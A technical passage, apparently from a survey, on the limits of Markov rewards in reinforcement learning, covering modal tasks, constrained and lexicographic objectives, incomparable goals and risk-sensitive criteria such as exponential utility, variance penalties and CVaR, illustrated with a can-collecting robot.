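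The can-gathering robot shows that they do. Suppose its owner deducts 5 points when the robot arrives at Far, but only if it couldn't drive back from there. If the road runs both ways, going far has an expected return of 7.2, which is better than the 6 from collecting at once. If the road is one-way, the expected return of going far falls to 7.2 − 0.8 × 5 = 3.2, so collecting at once is better. Yet each policy produces the same trajectories with the same probabilities in both environments, because neither ever tries to drive back. Any fixed reward must therefore rank the two policies in the same order in both environments.

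Adding the agent's history to the state doesn't help here, because the history is the same too. The state would have to include a fact about the road, such as whether there is a way back. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a designer could list the states from which the agent can return, but object that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary. The objection is weaker when the designer already has a good simulator, or when the agent can estimate where it can return from. Skalse and Abate mention existing algorithms that do something similar to avoid side effects.

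Modal tasks can also make an agent safer when its training environment is inaccurate. If the probability of slipping into a fire is too low in the simulator, an agent that avoids only the fire may walk too close to it. An agent that avoids every state from which it could quickly reach the fire has some margin for error.

### Comparing ways to specify a goal

Markov rewards are one of many ways to rank policies. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani and colleagues compare 17 of them. One method is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. For policies that depend only on the current state, they determine whether this relation holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs of methods.

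One of the alternatives, *linear temporal logic*, ranks policies by the probability that a logical statement about the run is true, such as "the agent eventually reaches the goal". Another applies an arbitrary function to a policy's expected return. The table gives examples of orderings that some methods can express and others can't.

| Ordering | Can express it | Cannot express it |
|---|---|---|
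| In an endless run, any chance of reaching the goal at each step, however small, is equally good, and no chance is worse | Temporal logic, average reward | Markov rewards, reward machines |
| Three deterministic policies in strict order, in an environment without chance | Markov rewards, average reward | Temporal logic |
| Two policies that differ only early in the run, in strict order | Markov rewards, temporal logic | Average reward |
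| A certain trajectory should have a probability of at least 50%, and more makes no difference | A function of expected return | Expected utility over trajectories |

In the first row, an agent with even a 0.1% chance per step of reaching the goal will almost certainly reach it eventually, while one with no chance never will. Discounted returns can't reproduce this jump because a tiny change in a policy changes its expected return only slightly. In the second row, temporal logic fails because the statement is either true or false on each of the three runs, so at least two of the policies must tie.

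Reward machines, temporal logic, average reward, functions of expected return and *regularised* rewards can each express some ordering that none of the others can. Regularised rewards subtract a penalty that depends on how the policy spreads its probability over actions. They can't express the task with the red and green buttons. For a deterministic policy, the penalty depends only on the action it takes, so the penalty works like another Markov reward and the equation for the four returns still holds.

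Abel and Ho's more recent table of goal languages lists average reward as more expressive than Markov reward. This is incorrect by Subramani and colleagues' definition, because Markov rewards can express the ordering in the third row of the table above and average reward can't. Abel and Ho also record which languages support dynamic programming, the standard method of computing values one step at a time. Subramani and colleagues leave such practical questions to later work, although they suspect that no practical algorithm can optimise their most expressive methods in general.

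Some of their results also depend on impractical constructions. For example, they prove that arbitrary functions of a trajectory's return can express as much as arbitrary utilities over whole trajectories. The proof chooses rewards and a discount factor so that no two trajectories have the same return. With γ = 0.1 and a different digit from 0 to 8 as the reward for each kind of step, the decimal digits of the return record each step of the trajectory, and the function can then assign any utility to it. The proof is valid, but a function that has to decode every digit of a return would be very hard for a learning algorithm to use.

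## Several objectives, hard constraints and incomparable goals

Many goals combine several concerns. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi that should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient, and ask whether a single number can capture the trade-offs. It can if the owner sets a fixed rate for trading one concern against another. Other ways of combining them usually violate one of the axioms.

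| Goal | What it violates |
|---|---|
| Maximise one expected return while keeping another above a limit | Independence and continuity |
| Make the lowest of several expected returns as high as possible | Independence |
| Put one concern strictly before another | Continuity |
| Add up totals that have different discount factors | Memorylessness |
| Leave some goods uncompared | Completeness |

### Limits on an expected total

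In a *constrained* decision process, the agent maximises its expected return under one reward while keeping its expected return under a second reward above a limit. Suppose the limit is 0, and write each option as a pair of expected returns. Then (1, 0) is better than (2, −1), which breaks the limit. Now mix each of them half-and-half with (0, 1):

½(1, 0) + ½(0, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)

½(2, −1) + ½(0, 1) = (1, 0)

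Both mixtures respect the limit, and the second has the higher first return, so the ranking reverses. Independence forbids this.

Continuity also fails. Since (1, 0) is better than (0, 0), which is better than (2, −1), continuity requires some mixture of (1, 0) and (2, −1) to be exactly as good as (0, 0). But any chance of (2, −1) pushes the second return below 0 and makes the mixture worse than (0, 0), and with no chance of it, the mixture is (1, 0), which is better. Bowling and colleagues show both failures in an environment with four histories, although in their example one history is within the limit in the first case and outside it in the second.

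Suppose the can-gathering robot's owner wants as many cans as possible but accepts a breakdown in at most 10% of runs. Going far causes a breakdown in 20% of runs, so the best policy is to toss a fair coin to choose between going far and collecting at once, which has an expected return of 6.6. Subtracting a penalty for each breakdown can't reliably produce this policy. If the penalty is below 6, going far is best, and if it is above 6, collecting at once is best. If the penalty is exactly 6, both policies and every mixture of them have an expected return of 6 after the penalty, including mixtures that break the 10% limit.

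Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the hope of finding the right penalty the "scalarization fallacy". In an example from the paper, an agent starts in a left or a right state, and only its first step counts. In the left state, it can stay and get 0 on both rewards, or move and get 1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained one. In the right state, it gets 1 on both. The constrained reward must average at least 0.

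If the agent starts on the left 50% of the time, it should always move. If it starts there 80% of the time, it should move with probability ¼, and if it always starts there, it should never move. With an ordinary Markov reward, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state, so no such reward can single out the right policy in all three cases.

Constrained problems are still tractable when all the rewards have the same discount factor. A linear program over occupancy measures finds a best policy, and with n constraints the policy needs to randomise in at most n states. Szepesvári notes that randomising can be hard to justify to customers or regulators. But if the policy must be deterministic, even checking whether one exists that meets the constraints is NP-hard.

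Methods for ordinary rewards can also help if the algorithm keeps adjusting the penalty, raising it when the policy breaks the limit and lowering it when the policy is within the limit. In Szepesvári's small simulation, this worked when the penalty changed faster than the policy. When the policy changed faster, the policy kept switching between the two extremes. With this method, the penalty is part of the learning process, and no fixed reward expresses the goal. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that fixed rewards also cannot express a wider class of goals, those defined by a convex function of how often the agent takes each action in each state.

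### Using limits to describe acceptable policies

Limits can also express some tasks that a single reward can't. In the task with the red and green buttons, Alice accepts only the policies that press a different colour in each room. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of green presses is 0 for red–red, 4.74 for red–green, 5.26 for green–red and 10 for green–green. A lower limit of 2 and an upper limit of 8 on this number allow exactly the two policies that Alice wants. The example comes from Miura, who writes the two limits as lower bounds on a two-dimensional reward.

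Miura proves that, for a finite list of acceptable and unacceptable policies, some set of lower limits separates the two groups if and only if no unacceptable policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of the acceptable policies' measures. A single limit is enough if and only if no weighted average of the acceptable measures equals a weighted average of the unacceptable ones. The button task does not meet the second condition because the acceptable pair and the unacceptable pair have the same average.

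For deterministic policies, the first condition holds unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have the same occupancy measure. This is because each deterministic policy's occupancy measure is a corner of the attainable set, and a corner can't be an average of other points in the set.

However, the limits apply to averages over runs. A robot that tosses a coin at the start and then presses the same colour forever averages 5 green presses, so it satisfies both limits without ever doing what Alice wants. Miura's result doesn't rule this out because it concerns only the listed policies. Adding a memory of the last button pressed is a better solution for this task, and it also makes an ordinary reward possible.

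### The weighted-sum theorem

Suppose now that there are k Markov rewards with the same discount factor, and that J₁ to J_k are a policy's expected returns under them. Skalse and Abate consider any rule that ranks policies using only these k numbers. They prove that if a single Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order, then so does a weighted sum,

w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_kR_k.

The proof uses the linearity of expected return. Let J be the expected return under the single reward. If two policies have the same J₁ to J_k, the rule can't distinguish them, so they must also have the same J. Any change in the occupancy measure that leaves J₁ to J_k alone therefore leaves J alone. By a standard fact of linear algebra, J must then be a weighted sum of J₁ to J_k plus a constant. (The printed proof omits the constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

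Neither the theorem nor the separate rewards determine the weights, which may even be negative. The weights also depend on the units. If the owner counts cans in dozens instead of singly, the weight on cans must be 12 times as large to keep the same ranking. So the weights work as exchange rates between rewards whose units are arbitrary.

Skalse and Abate compare their result to Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining the preferences of a group. Harsanyi assumed that the group and each of its members have vNM utilities. He proved that if the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. In reinforcement learning, the objectives correspond to the members and the trajectories to the outcomes.

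The version of Harsanyi's theorem that Skalse and Abate cite assumes finitely many outcomes and applies its condition to every lottery over them. But an environment can have infinitely many trajectories, and policies can produce only some of the lotteries over those trajectories. Skalse and Abate point out that Harsanyi's conclusion can fail under these weaker conditions, so their theorem needed its own proof.

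### Worst-case and priority rules

One rule ranks policies by the lowest of their expected returns across the rewards. For example, suppose an agent can give a treat to one of two children, and each child has a reward that counts that child's treats. Giving it to the first child has expected returns of (1, 0), giving it to the second has (0, 1), and tossing a coin has (½, ½). The rule ranks the coin toss above the other two policies. Under any Markov reward, the coin toss's expected return is halfway between theirs, so it can't be higher than both.

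Skalse and Abate suggest that such rules need an agent that remembers how much of each reward it has received. If the rewards share a discount factor, the agent doesn't need this memory. A policy that depends only on the current state, though it may need to randomise, can match the occupancy measure of any history-dependent policy, and therefore all of its expected returns. The owner of a single robot might still want it to take turns between the children within each run, but that goal is about what happens in a run, not about expected returns.

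According to Skalse and Abate, no Markov reward can express the worst-case rule unless one reward always has the lowest expected return. They overlook a second exception. If all the rewards rank policies alike, as rewards with expected returns J₁ and 2J₁ do, the lowest return also gives that ranking. This holds even if J₁ is positive for some policies and negative for others, in which case neither reward always has the lowest return.

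Another rule, called *lexicographic*, ranks policies by the first reward and uses the second only to break ties. Suppose the robot's owner wants as few breakdowns as possible, and cares about cans only after that. Among the deterministic policies, any penalty above 6 per breakdown gives the right order, with collecting at once first, going far second and shuttling last.

No penalty is large enough to match the owner's rule for all randomised policies. Suppose one robot goes far half the time and otherwise collects at once, while another shuttles 17% of the time and otherwise collects at once. If we discount breakdowns in the same way as rewards, the first robot has 0.1 breakdowns on average and the second has about 0.097. The second is therefore better under the owner's rule, even though its expected return from cans is 4.98 and the first robot's is 6.6. The penalty has to exceed about 475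 to rank the second robot higher. If the second robot shuttles 17.5% of the time, the penalty has to exceed about 2,900, and the required penalty grows without limit as the two breakdown rates approach each other.

Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can represent a lexicographic rule that includes two rewards which each distinguish some policies and rank them neither identically nor in exactly opposite ways. An owner who only needs the best policy in this environment can ignore the problem and set the penalty at 7.

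### Utilities with several components

Lexicographic preferences violate continuity but can satisfy the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. In the 1950s, Melvin Hausner showed that without the continuity axiom, every lottery still has an expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers that we compare lexicographically.

As Shakerinava and colleagues restate the theorem, the list is unique up to a wider set of changes than an ordinary utility. With two components, we can replace them by

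a₁u₁ + b₁ and a₂u₂ + c·u₁ + b₂,

where a₁ and a₂ are positive and c can be any number. Each component has its own zero and unit, as usual. We can also add any multiple of the first component to the second, because the second matters only between lotteries with the same first component. So in a lexicographic goal, even ratios of differences in the second component have no meaning between outcomes that differ in the first.

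For sequences of steps, Shakerinava and colleagues add their amended form of memorylessness and get the formula

u(t·h) = r(t) + Γ(t)·u(h),

where r(t) is a list of rewards and Γ(t) is a matrix that takes the place of the multiplier. Γ(t) can change the second component by a multiple of the first, but never the reverse.

Their claim that a finite number of components is always enough isn't true for some sets of preferences over histories of any length. Suppose an owner first maximises the chance of at least one can, then the chance of at least two, then of at least three, and so on without end. These preferences satisfy all the theorem's axioms but need a separate component for every number of cans. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) gives a representation that allows infinitely many dimensions.

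### One outcome to avoid above all

Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how many components a particular goal needs. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore study a simple case with one unsafe outcome and the following axiom.

- *Safety First.* Any lottery with a chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every lottery without one.

If preferences among safe lotteries satisfy continuity, two components are enough. The first is the chance of staying safe, minus 1, and the second is the expected utility with the unsafe outcome counted as 0. For a safe step t that doesn't end the run, the second component is

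(chance that the rest of the run is safe) × r(t) + m(t) × (second component of the rest).

The reward for a step therefore counts only if the run stays safe afterwards. A robot that collects cans and then has an accident gets no credit for the cans. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* derives a similar theorem for single choices directly from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. In this version, preferences are continuous only within one set of lotteries.

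Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that a lexicographic agent, unlike a constrained one, always has a deterministic best policy that depends only on the current state and is best from every starting state. They conclude that this familiar property doesn't rely on continuity. Constrained problems can lack it because they violate independence as well as continuity. However, the theorem assumes that each component's own multiplier is below 1. In the Safety First model, their main example, the multiplier for safety is 1, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover that model when runs can last forever.

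An appendix to the same paper compares penalties, limits and priorities for an agent that plans a path around an unsafe region. The three differ in similar ways when the robot chooses between the two piles.

| Instruction about breakdowns | Best policy with 10 cans at Far | Best policy with 11 cans at Far |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 5 for each | Go far | Go far |
| Subtract 7 for each | Collect at once | Go far |
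| At most 10% of runs | Toss a fair coin | Toss a fair coin |
| As few as possible, then maximise cans | Collect at once | Collect at once |

A large enough gain in cans always outweighs a penalty for breakdowns. Strict priority never allows this, which is also its main drawback, because a robot with this goal would give up any number of cans to lower the chance of a breakdown by one in a billion. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals that allow no trade-offs may be uncommon.

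### Objectives with different discount factors

The weighted-sum theorem assumes that all the objectives have the same discount factor. If the discount factors differ, sometimes no Markov reward can represent even a weighted sum of the objectives' returns. Pitis proved this in the 2023 paper with the example of an agent choosing each day between work and play.

Suppose we combine two totals with weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them 0. Let V₁ and V₂ be the totals that the agent will get from tomorrow onwards. The value of today's step and everything after it is

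w₁(r₁ + γ₁V₁) + w₂(r₂ + γ₂V₂).

A Markov reward r with a multiplier m would have to give the same value for every plan, so that

r + m(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂)

equals the expression above. If different plans can change V₁ and V₂ separately, m must equal both γ₁ and γ₂. This is impossible when the discount factors differ, even if the multiplier may vary from step to step.

In the example, the best plan on the first day is to play once and then work forever. To follow this plan, the agent must keep discounting from the first day, multiplying the value of play by 0.5 and the value of work by 0.9 for each day of delay. Working forever is worth 3.00 if it starts immediately, so it is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70 if it starts on the second day. A day of play is worth 0.5 undiscounted, so playing on the second day and then working forever is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68. This is less than 2.70, so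 the agent should work on the second day.

An agent is in the same state on two days, but it should play on the first and work on the second. No Markov reward makes this the only best plan, because if playing and working are both best in that state, playing on both days is best too.

Pitis keeps track of one extra number for each objective, its current weight, which makes the reward Markov in the enlarged state. But the relative weights change over time. After ten days, play has only about 0.3% of its original weight relative to work, so an agent that serves an impatient person and a patient one will eventually ignore the impatient one. Restarting the agent would restore the original weights, so the goal depends on when the agent started. Two people who share the agent might reasonably object to that.

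### Goods that can't be compared

Every rule so far has ranked every pair of policies, as the completeness axiom requires. McCarthy and colleagues report that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves found this axiom "very dubious". In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues use it as their main example of how writing down a reward restricts a designer.

They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that we can't say one thing is greater than another without saying in what respect. A stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it can't just be greater. The same may be true of happiness and justice, or of a walk on the beach and breakfast. A reward function would have to measure both items in each pair on a single scale.

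A small improvement to one of two options can show whether someone is indifferent between them or unable to compare them. For example, someone might be unable to say whether a walk or a breakfast is better. If they found the two equally good, adding good coffee to the breakfast would make it better than the walk. If they still can't say which is better, they weren't indifferent between the original two.

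Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that much of utility theory still holds without completeness. There is still a utility that gives the better lottery a higher score whenever the person has a preference. But it also gives scores to lotteries that the person can't compare, so we can't recover the person's preferences from it. A list of utilities can avoid this problem if one lottery counts as at least as good as another only when it scores at least as high on every utility in the list. McCarthy and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind without assuming completeness or continuity.

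One reply is that an agent has to act, and its actions will settle the trade-off anyway, so the designer might as well settle it in advance with a reward. To test this reply, suppose the robot's owner cares about both cans and quiet but can't compare them.

| Plan | Cans | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 3 |

A is better than C on both counts, but the owner can't compare B with either of them. A robot that starts with A and accepts any plan that isn't worse than its current one might trade A for B and then B for C, ending up with a worse plan than it started with. A robot that maximises a weighted sum avoids this. If cans and quiet have equal weights, for example, it swaps A for B and then keeps B.

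The reply is also right about choosing a single policy. The expected returns that policies can achieve form a convex set with finitely many corners. So if no other policy is at least as good as a given policy on every objective and better on one, some weighted sum of the objectives with positive weights makes the given policy best, although others may tie with it. An owner who would accept any such compromise in one environment can therefore get one from a Markov reward.

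But this doesn't show that the reward expresses the owner's goal. The weights rank B above A, which the owner never did, and different weights would rank A above B. If the environment changes, the robot will apply these arbitrary weights to choices the owner never considered. The robot could also avoid the bad series of swaps by remembering that it gave up A and refusing anything worse than A. This rule respects the owner's incomplete preferences, but it depends on the robot's past choices.

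The reply therefore establishes that rewards can produce acceptable behaviour, which is weaker than the claim that they can express all goals. Abel and colleagues suggest that designers should know which goals the axioms exclude and stay open to other ways of describing goals, but they don't ask researchers to abandon rewards.

### "Reward is enough" and the reply

In "Reward is Enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness would need perception to recognise dirty dishes and memory to know where the dishes belong. On this view, these abilities develop because they help the agent earn reward, and they don't each need a separate goal.

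In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) accept that reward is important but object to limiting it to a single number. They argue that animals and people have several separate drives, and that agents with several explicit objectives would be a better basis for general intelligence. They also argue that a powerful agent with a single reward would be too likely to act unsafely or unethically.

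Silver and colleagues don't claim that every goal has a reward, so the weighted-sum theorem doesn't refute them. An agent could become highly intelligent by maximising one reward even if many other goals have none. Evidence that animals have several drives doesn't refute them either, since an animal's drives might all serve a single measure such as reproductive success.

The theorem matters more to the argument about safety. If a single Markov reward combines safety with other objectives, it must do so at a fixed exchange rate. The owner of the robot with a penalty of 7 might believe that the penalty prevents trips to Far, but one extra can is enough to change the best policy. Separate objectives would let the owner set a limit or a strict priority instead. Someone would still have to choose the limit or the order of priority, and a bad choice can be as harmful as a badly chosen weight.

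## Expected return and risk-sensitive objectives

Even an owner with a single objective may care about more than its average. Skalse and Abate point out that we might prefer a policy that reliably yields a return of 5 to one that yields 11 or 0 with equal probability, although the second averages 5.5. How to interpret this preference depends on what the rewards measure.

### Two kinds of risk aversion

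Suppose first that the numbers are amounts of money. Skalse and Abate note that most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than an even chance of $2,000,000 or nothing, even though the gamble pays $1,000,000 on average. A vNM utility can represent this preference by rising more slowly as the amount grows. If utility is the square root of the money, for example, the sure amount has a utility of about 949 and the gamble an expected utility of about 707. Someone who maximises this expected utility is risk-averse about money, and the utility function accounts for all of that aversion.

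Now suppose the numbers are themselves vNM utilities. An even chance of 11 or 0 has an expected utility of 5.5, so an owner who prefers a sure 5 contradicts the numbers and should correct them. Keeping the numbers and adding a penalty for risk would count the same dislike of gambling twice.

So aversion to spread in the return makes sense only if the return isn't already the owner's vNM utility. In practice it often isn't, because designers often choose rewards that count something, such as cans, points or dollars. The question is then whether some other Markov reward can express the owner's attitude to gambles over the original return.

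The best-behaved case is *exponential utility*, which replaces a return G by

(1 − e^(−λG))/λ.

The number λ sets the strength of the risk aversion. The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the sure return that is as good as the gamble, and it lets us compare gambles on the original scale. With λ = 0.1, the even chance of 11 or 0 has a certainty equivalent of about 4.06, so the sure 5 is better. As λ falls towards 0, the certainty equivalent rises towards the mean of 5.5, and the gamble becomes better than the sure 5 once λ is below about 0.033. If returns follow a normal distribution, the certainty equivalent is the mean minus λ/2 times the variance.

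The signs are easy to get wrong. Skalse and Abate print the formula as 1 − e^(αc) with a positive α, which falls as the return c rises and would make an agent seek the lowest return. *Beyond Expectation* (2026), a paper on learning with exponential utility, describes a similar problem. Its risk-averse setting uses a negative parameter β, so an agent that maximises β times its immediate reward picks the smallest reward available.

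### Exponential utility one step at a time

Without discounting, exponential utility fits the formula that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derived from memorylessness, in which each step has a reward and a reward multiplier. Let r be the first reward and G′ the sum of the later ones. Since G = r + G′, we have e^(−λG) = e^(−λr) × e^(−λG′), and therefore

(1 − e^(−λG))/λ = (1 − e^(−λr))/λ + e^(−λr) × (1 − e^(−λG′))/λ.

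The last fraction is the utility of everything after the first step. So the step's new reward is (1 − e^(−λr))/λ, and its multiplier is e^(−λr). The values below use λ = 0.1.

| Original reward | New reward | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.32 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 4.51 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1.05 | 1.11 |

If the can-gathering robot doesn't discount, going far has an expected utility of 0.8 × 6.32 = 5.06 and collecting at once has 4.51, so the robot should still go far with this much caution. If λ is above about 0.19, it should collect at once.

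Since the multipliers are positive, an agent with exponential utility can be cautious without remembering how much it has earned.

Steps with negative rewards have multipliers above 1, so the expected utility can be minus infinity when runs have no fixed limit. Suppose an agent in a maze gets −1 per step and has a 5% chance of escaping at each step. Its expected return is −20. But with λ = 0.1, each extra step multiplies the remaining utility by about 1.105 and happens with probability 0.95. The product of these numbers is above 1, so the expected utility is minus infinity. The same is true of an agent with only a 4% chance of escaping, so the objective can't rank the two agents.

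Howard and Matheson's "Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes" (1972) gives an equation for solving such problems. In it, the value of a step is its original reward plus the certainty equivalent of the value of the next state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh cite Jaquette (1976) as early work connecting reward with utility.

### What a fixed discount changes

With a discount factor γ, the return is G = r + γG′, so e^(−λG) factors into e^(−λr) and e^(−λγG′). The agent therefore evaluates the rest of the run with risk sensitivity λγ instead of λ. Exponential utilities with different risk sensitivities are not positive affine transformations of each other, so no reward and multiplier can turn one into the other.

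This makes the agent more willing to take later gambles. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent must choose between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0. If the choice comes immediately, the agent with λ = 0.1 should take the sure 5. If it comes after 11 steps without reward, the strength of its risk aversion has fallen to 0.1 × 0.9¹¹, or about 0.031. This is below the break-even point of 0.033, so the best plan, judged from the start, is to take the gamble. Adding the same 11 steps before both options therefore reverses the agent's preference, which violates memorylessness.

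The best policy may then need to take different actions in the same state at different times, as *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) also notes. Chung and Sobel (1987) showed how to find such policies by adjusting the strength of risk aversion at each step.

### No curved utility of return is itself a return

Skalse and Abate prove a more general result for discounted returns. If two Markov rewards have the same discount factor γ, with 0.5 ≤ γ < 1, and their returns rank all infinite sequences of steps in the same order, then one return is a positive affine transformation of the other.

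We can prove this more simply than they do by using sequences in place of lotteries. Let b be the step with the highest reward under the first reward function, and w the step with the lowest. Consider sequences that contain only these two steps. If γ = ½, the first position has half of the total weight, the second a quarter, and so on. Choosing the positions for b is then like choosing the digits of a binary number, so b can have any share of the weight between 0 and 1. The same is true for larger γ, but for smaller γ some shares are impossible. With γ = 0.4, for example, the first position has 60% of the weight, so b can't have a share between 40% and 60%.

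Now take any sequence x. Under the first reward, its return is some fraction p of the way from the return of repeating w forever to the return of repeating b forever. Some sequence of b's and w's has the same fraction p, so it ties with x. Because both rewards rank sequences the same way, the two sequences also tie under the second reward, and the return of x is again the fraction p of the way from the w extreme to the b extreme. As in the uniqueness proof for vNM utility, the two returns can therefore differ only in their zero point and unit.

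Suppose an owner wants a new reward whose return is always the square root of the old return. Taking square roots preserves the ranking of sure sequences, so the theorem applies, and the new return would have to be an affine function of the old one. The square root is not affine, so no such reward exists. The same argument rules out logarithmic, quadratic and exponential utilities of a discounted return.

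Skalse and Abate say it isn't clear whether the theorem needs the condition on γ. The theorem does need some lower limit on γ. Suppose γ = 0.1, and three kinds of step have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The first step where two sequences differ always decides which has the higher return, because the later steps together count for too little to reverse it. Changing the reward of 2 to 3 leaves the order of the sequences unchanged, but no change of zero and unit turns 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 3.

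The theorem requires one fixed discount factor below 1, so it doesn't contradict the result for undiscounted exponential utility, where the multiplier e^(−λr) varies with the reward. Skalse and Abate explain their result by saying that the value of a gamble may depend on what the agent has already earned. This is true of most curved utilities, but not of undiscounted exponential utility.

The theorem also assumes that the two rewards agree about every sequence of steps, including impossible ones. In a tree-shaped environment, only one history leads to each state that matters, so the state determines the history. A new reward can therefore make the return any function of the original return, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. Suppose the can-gathering robot can't move back from Far. Collecting the big pile always gives a return of 9, so a new reward of 3.33 for collecting at Far gives the desired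 return of √9 = 3. If the robot can move back, it might collect the big pile after three moves. The original return is then 7.29, whose square root is 2.7, but the new return is 0.9³ × 3.33 = 2.43.

As with modal tasks, Skalse and Abate object that the designer would have to know the environment in detail, and they add that the reward may fail in other environments. If the trip to Far took two steps, for example, the robot would need a reward of 3.51 for collecting there instead of 3.33. This is a fair objection to using such rewards in unknown environments, but it doesn't show that a particular task has no suitable reward.

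### Variance penalties

Square roots and exponentials of the return are vNM utilities, even where no Markov reward represents them. Other risk-sensitive objectives have no vNM utility. A common one is the mean return minus a penalty coefficient times the variance of the return. With a coefficient of 0.5, a sure return of 0.4 beats a coin flip for 0 or 1. But if either option is offered only with probability 0.5, and the agent otherwise gets 2, the coin flip becomes the better option, a reversal that no vNM utility allows.

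| Option | On its own | Mixed evenly with a sure 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.5 × 0 = **0.4** | 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.88 |
| Coin flip for 0 or 1 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 | 1.25 − 0.5 × 0.6875 = **0.906** |

*Each entry is the mean minus half the variance; the better option is in bold.*

This violates independence. The sure 0.4 has no variance on its own, but in a mixture with 2 it is far from the 2, while the coin flip sometimes gives 1, which is closer. No expected return can reproduce this ranking, even if the rewards depend on the whole past, because expected utility always satisfies independence.

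A variance penalty also penalizes unexpectedly good outcomes. With the same penalty, a free 10% chance of winning 30 has a mean of 3 and a variance of 81, so it scores −37.5 and the agent would turn it down. This seems a good reason not to treat variance-penalized return as anyone's real goal.

Bowling and colleagues discuss a case in which an agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty for variance is large enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. A policy without access to the first reward can't do this. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, and say that adding the missing information to the state can overcome it.

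That works for the best policy but not for the ranking. The table uses a penalty of 3 and lets the agent remember its first reward.

| Policy | Possible totals | Mean minus 3 × variance |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the opposite | Always 1 | 1 |
| Always choose 1 | 1 or 2, equally likely | 0.75 |
| Choose 1 after a 0, toss a coin after a 1 | 1 (75%) or 2 (25%) | 0.69 |

The third policy is an even mixture of the first two, yet it scores lower than both. Under any Markov reward, even one that depends on the agent's memory, the mixture's expected return would be halfway between theirs.

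Bowling and colleagues are right that the fifth axiom fails here. With a factor of 1, the axiom would require an even chance of 2 or 0 to be as good as a sure 1, and no other factor works for all lotteries. But memorylessness holds, because a known first reward raises every later total by the same amount and doesn't change the variance. The equivalence of these two axioms assumes independence, which fails here, and adding information to the state can't restore it.

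Memory does help with the best policy, for a reason that carries over to other objectives. The variance of G is the average of (G − b)² when b is the mean, and any other b gives a larger average. If we fix b at the best policy's mean, which is 1 in this example, the agent can maximise the expected value of

G − 3(G − 1)².

This is an expected utility that assigns −3, 1 and −1 to totals of 0, 1 and 2, and choosing the opposite is the best policy under it. But it gives a value of 0 to always choosing 1 and a value of 0.5 to the policy with the coin toss, which reverses their order. The right b also depends on the environment, so a utility that works in one environment may be wrong in another.

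### Conditional value at risk

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction τ of cases. Suppose γ = 0.9. If the can-gathering robot goes far, it gets a return of 9 with probability 0.8, and breaks down and gets 0 with probability 0.2. If it collects at once, it always gets 6. In the worst half of cases, going far ends in a breakdown two times out of five, so the average return is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, and an owner who cares only about that half prefers collecting at once. The two policies tie at τ = 0.6, and going far is better for larger τ.

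Independence fails for this objective too. Suppose each plan happens half the time, and otherwise the owner receives 20. The worst half now consists of all the plan's outcomes, good and bad, so going far scores 7.2 and collecting at once still scores 6. Adding the same chance of 20 to both plans has changed which one is better.

As with variance, fixing an extra number, here a threshold b, turns the search for the best policy into an expected-utility problem. CVaR is the highest value, over all b, of b minus 1/τ times the average shortfall below b. If b is 6 and τ is a half, collecting at once has no shortfall and scores 6. Going far falls short by 6 in a fifth of cases, so it scores 6 − 1.2/0.5 = 3.6. The best threshold for going far is 9, which gives 9 − 1.8/0.5 = 5.4, as before. We can therefore find the best policy for each threshold and keep the policy and threshold with the highest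 score.

People can also care mainly about the best cases. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* defines an optimistic version that averages the top fraction of returns. It suits searches, such as those for new algorithms, where one exceptional result is very valuable and users can discard the poor ones.

### Which objectives need no memory

Dynamic programming works backwards from the end of a run and keeps only the best continuation from each state. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, ask which objectives this method can optimise exactly when runs have a fixed length and there is no discounting. They prove that any such objective must have two properties:

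- *Independence.* This is the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, applied to distributions of returns. Dynamic programming needs it because chance may lead to several next states, and the method chooses the best continuation for each state separately.
- *Translation.* Adding the same constant to every return doesn't reverse the order. Otherwise the best continuation would depend on how much the agent had already earned.

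Among objectives that vary continuously with the distribution of returns, only the mean and exponential utility have both properties, apart from equivalent ways of writing them. Independence and continuity imply that the objective is the expected value of some utility f. We can then use the uniqueness of utility to find f. By the translation property, f(x + c) and f(x) represent the same preferences over lotteries of x, so they can differ only in zero and unit. If we set f(0) = 0, then

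f(x + c) = f(c) + a(c)·f(x), with a(c) greater than 0.

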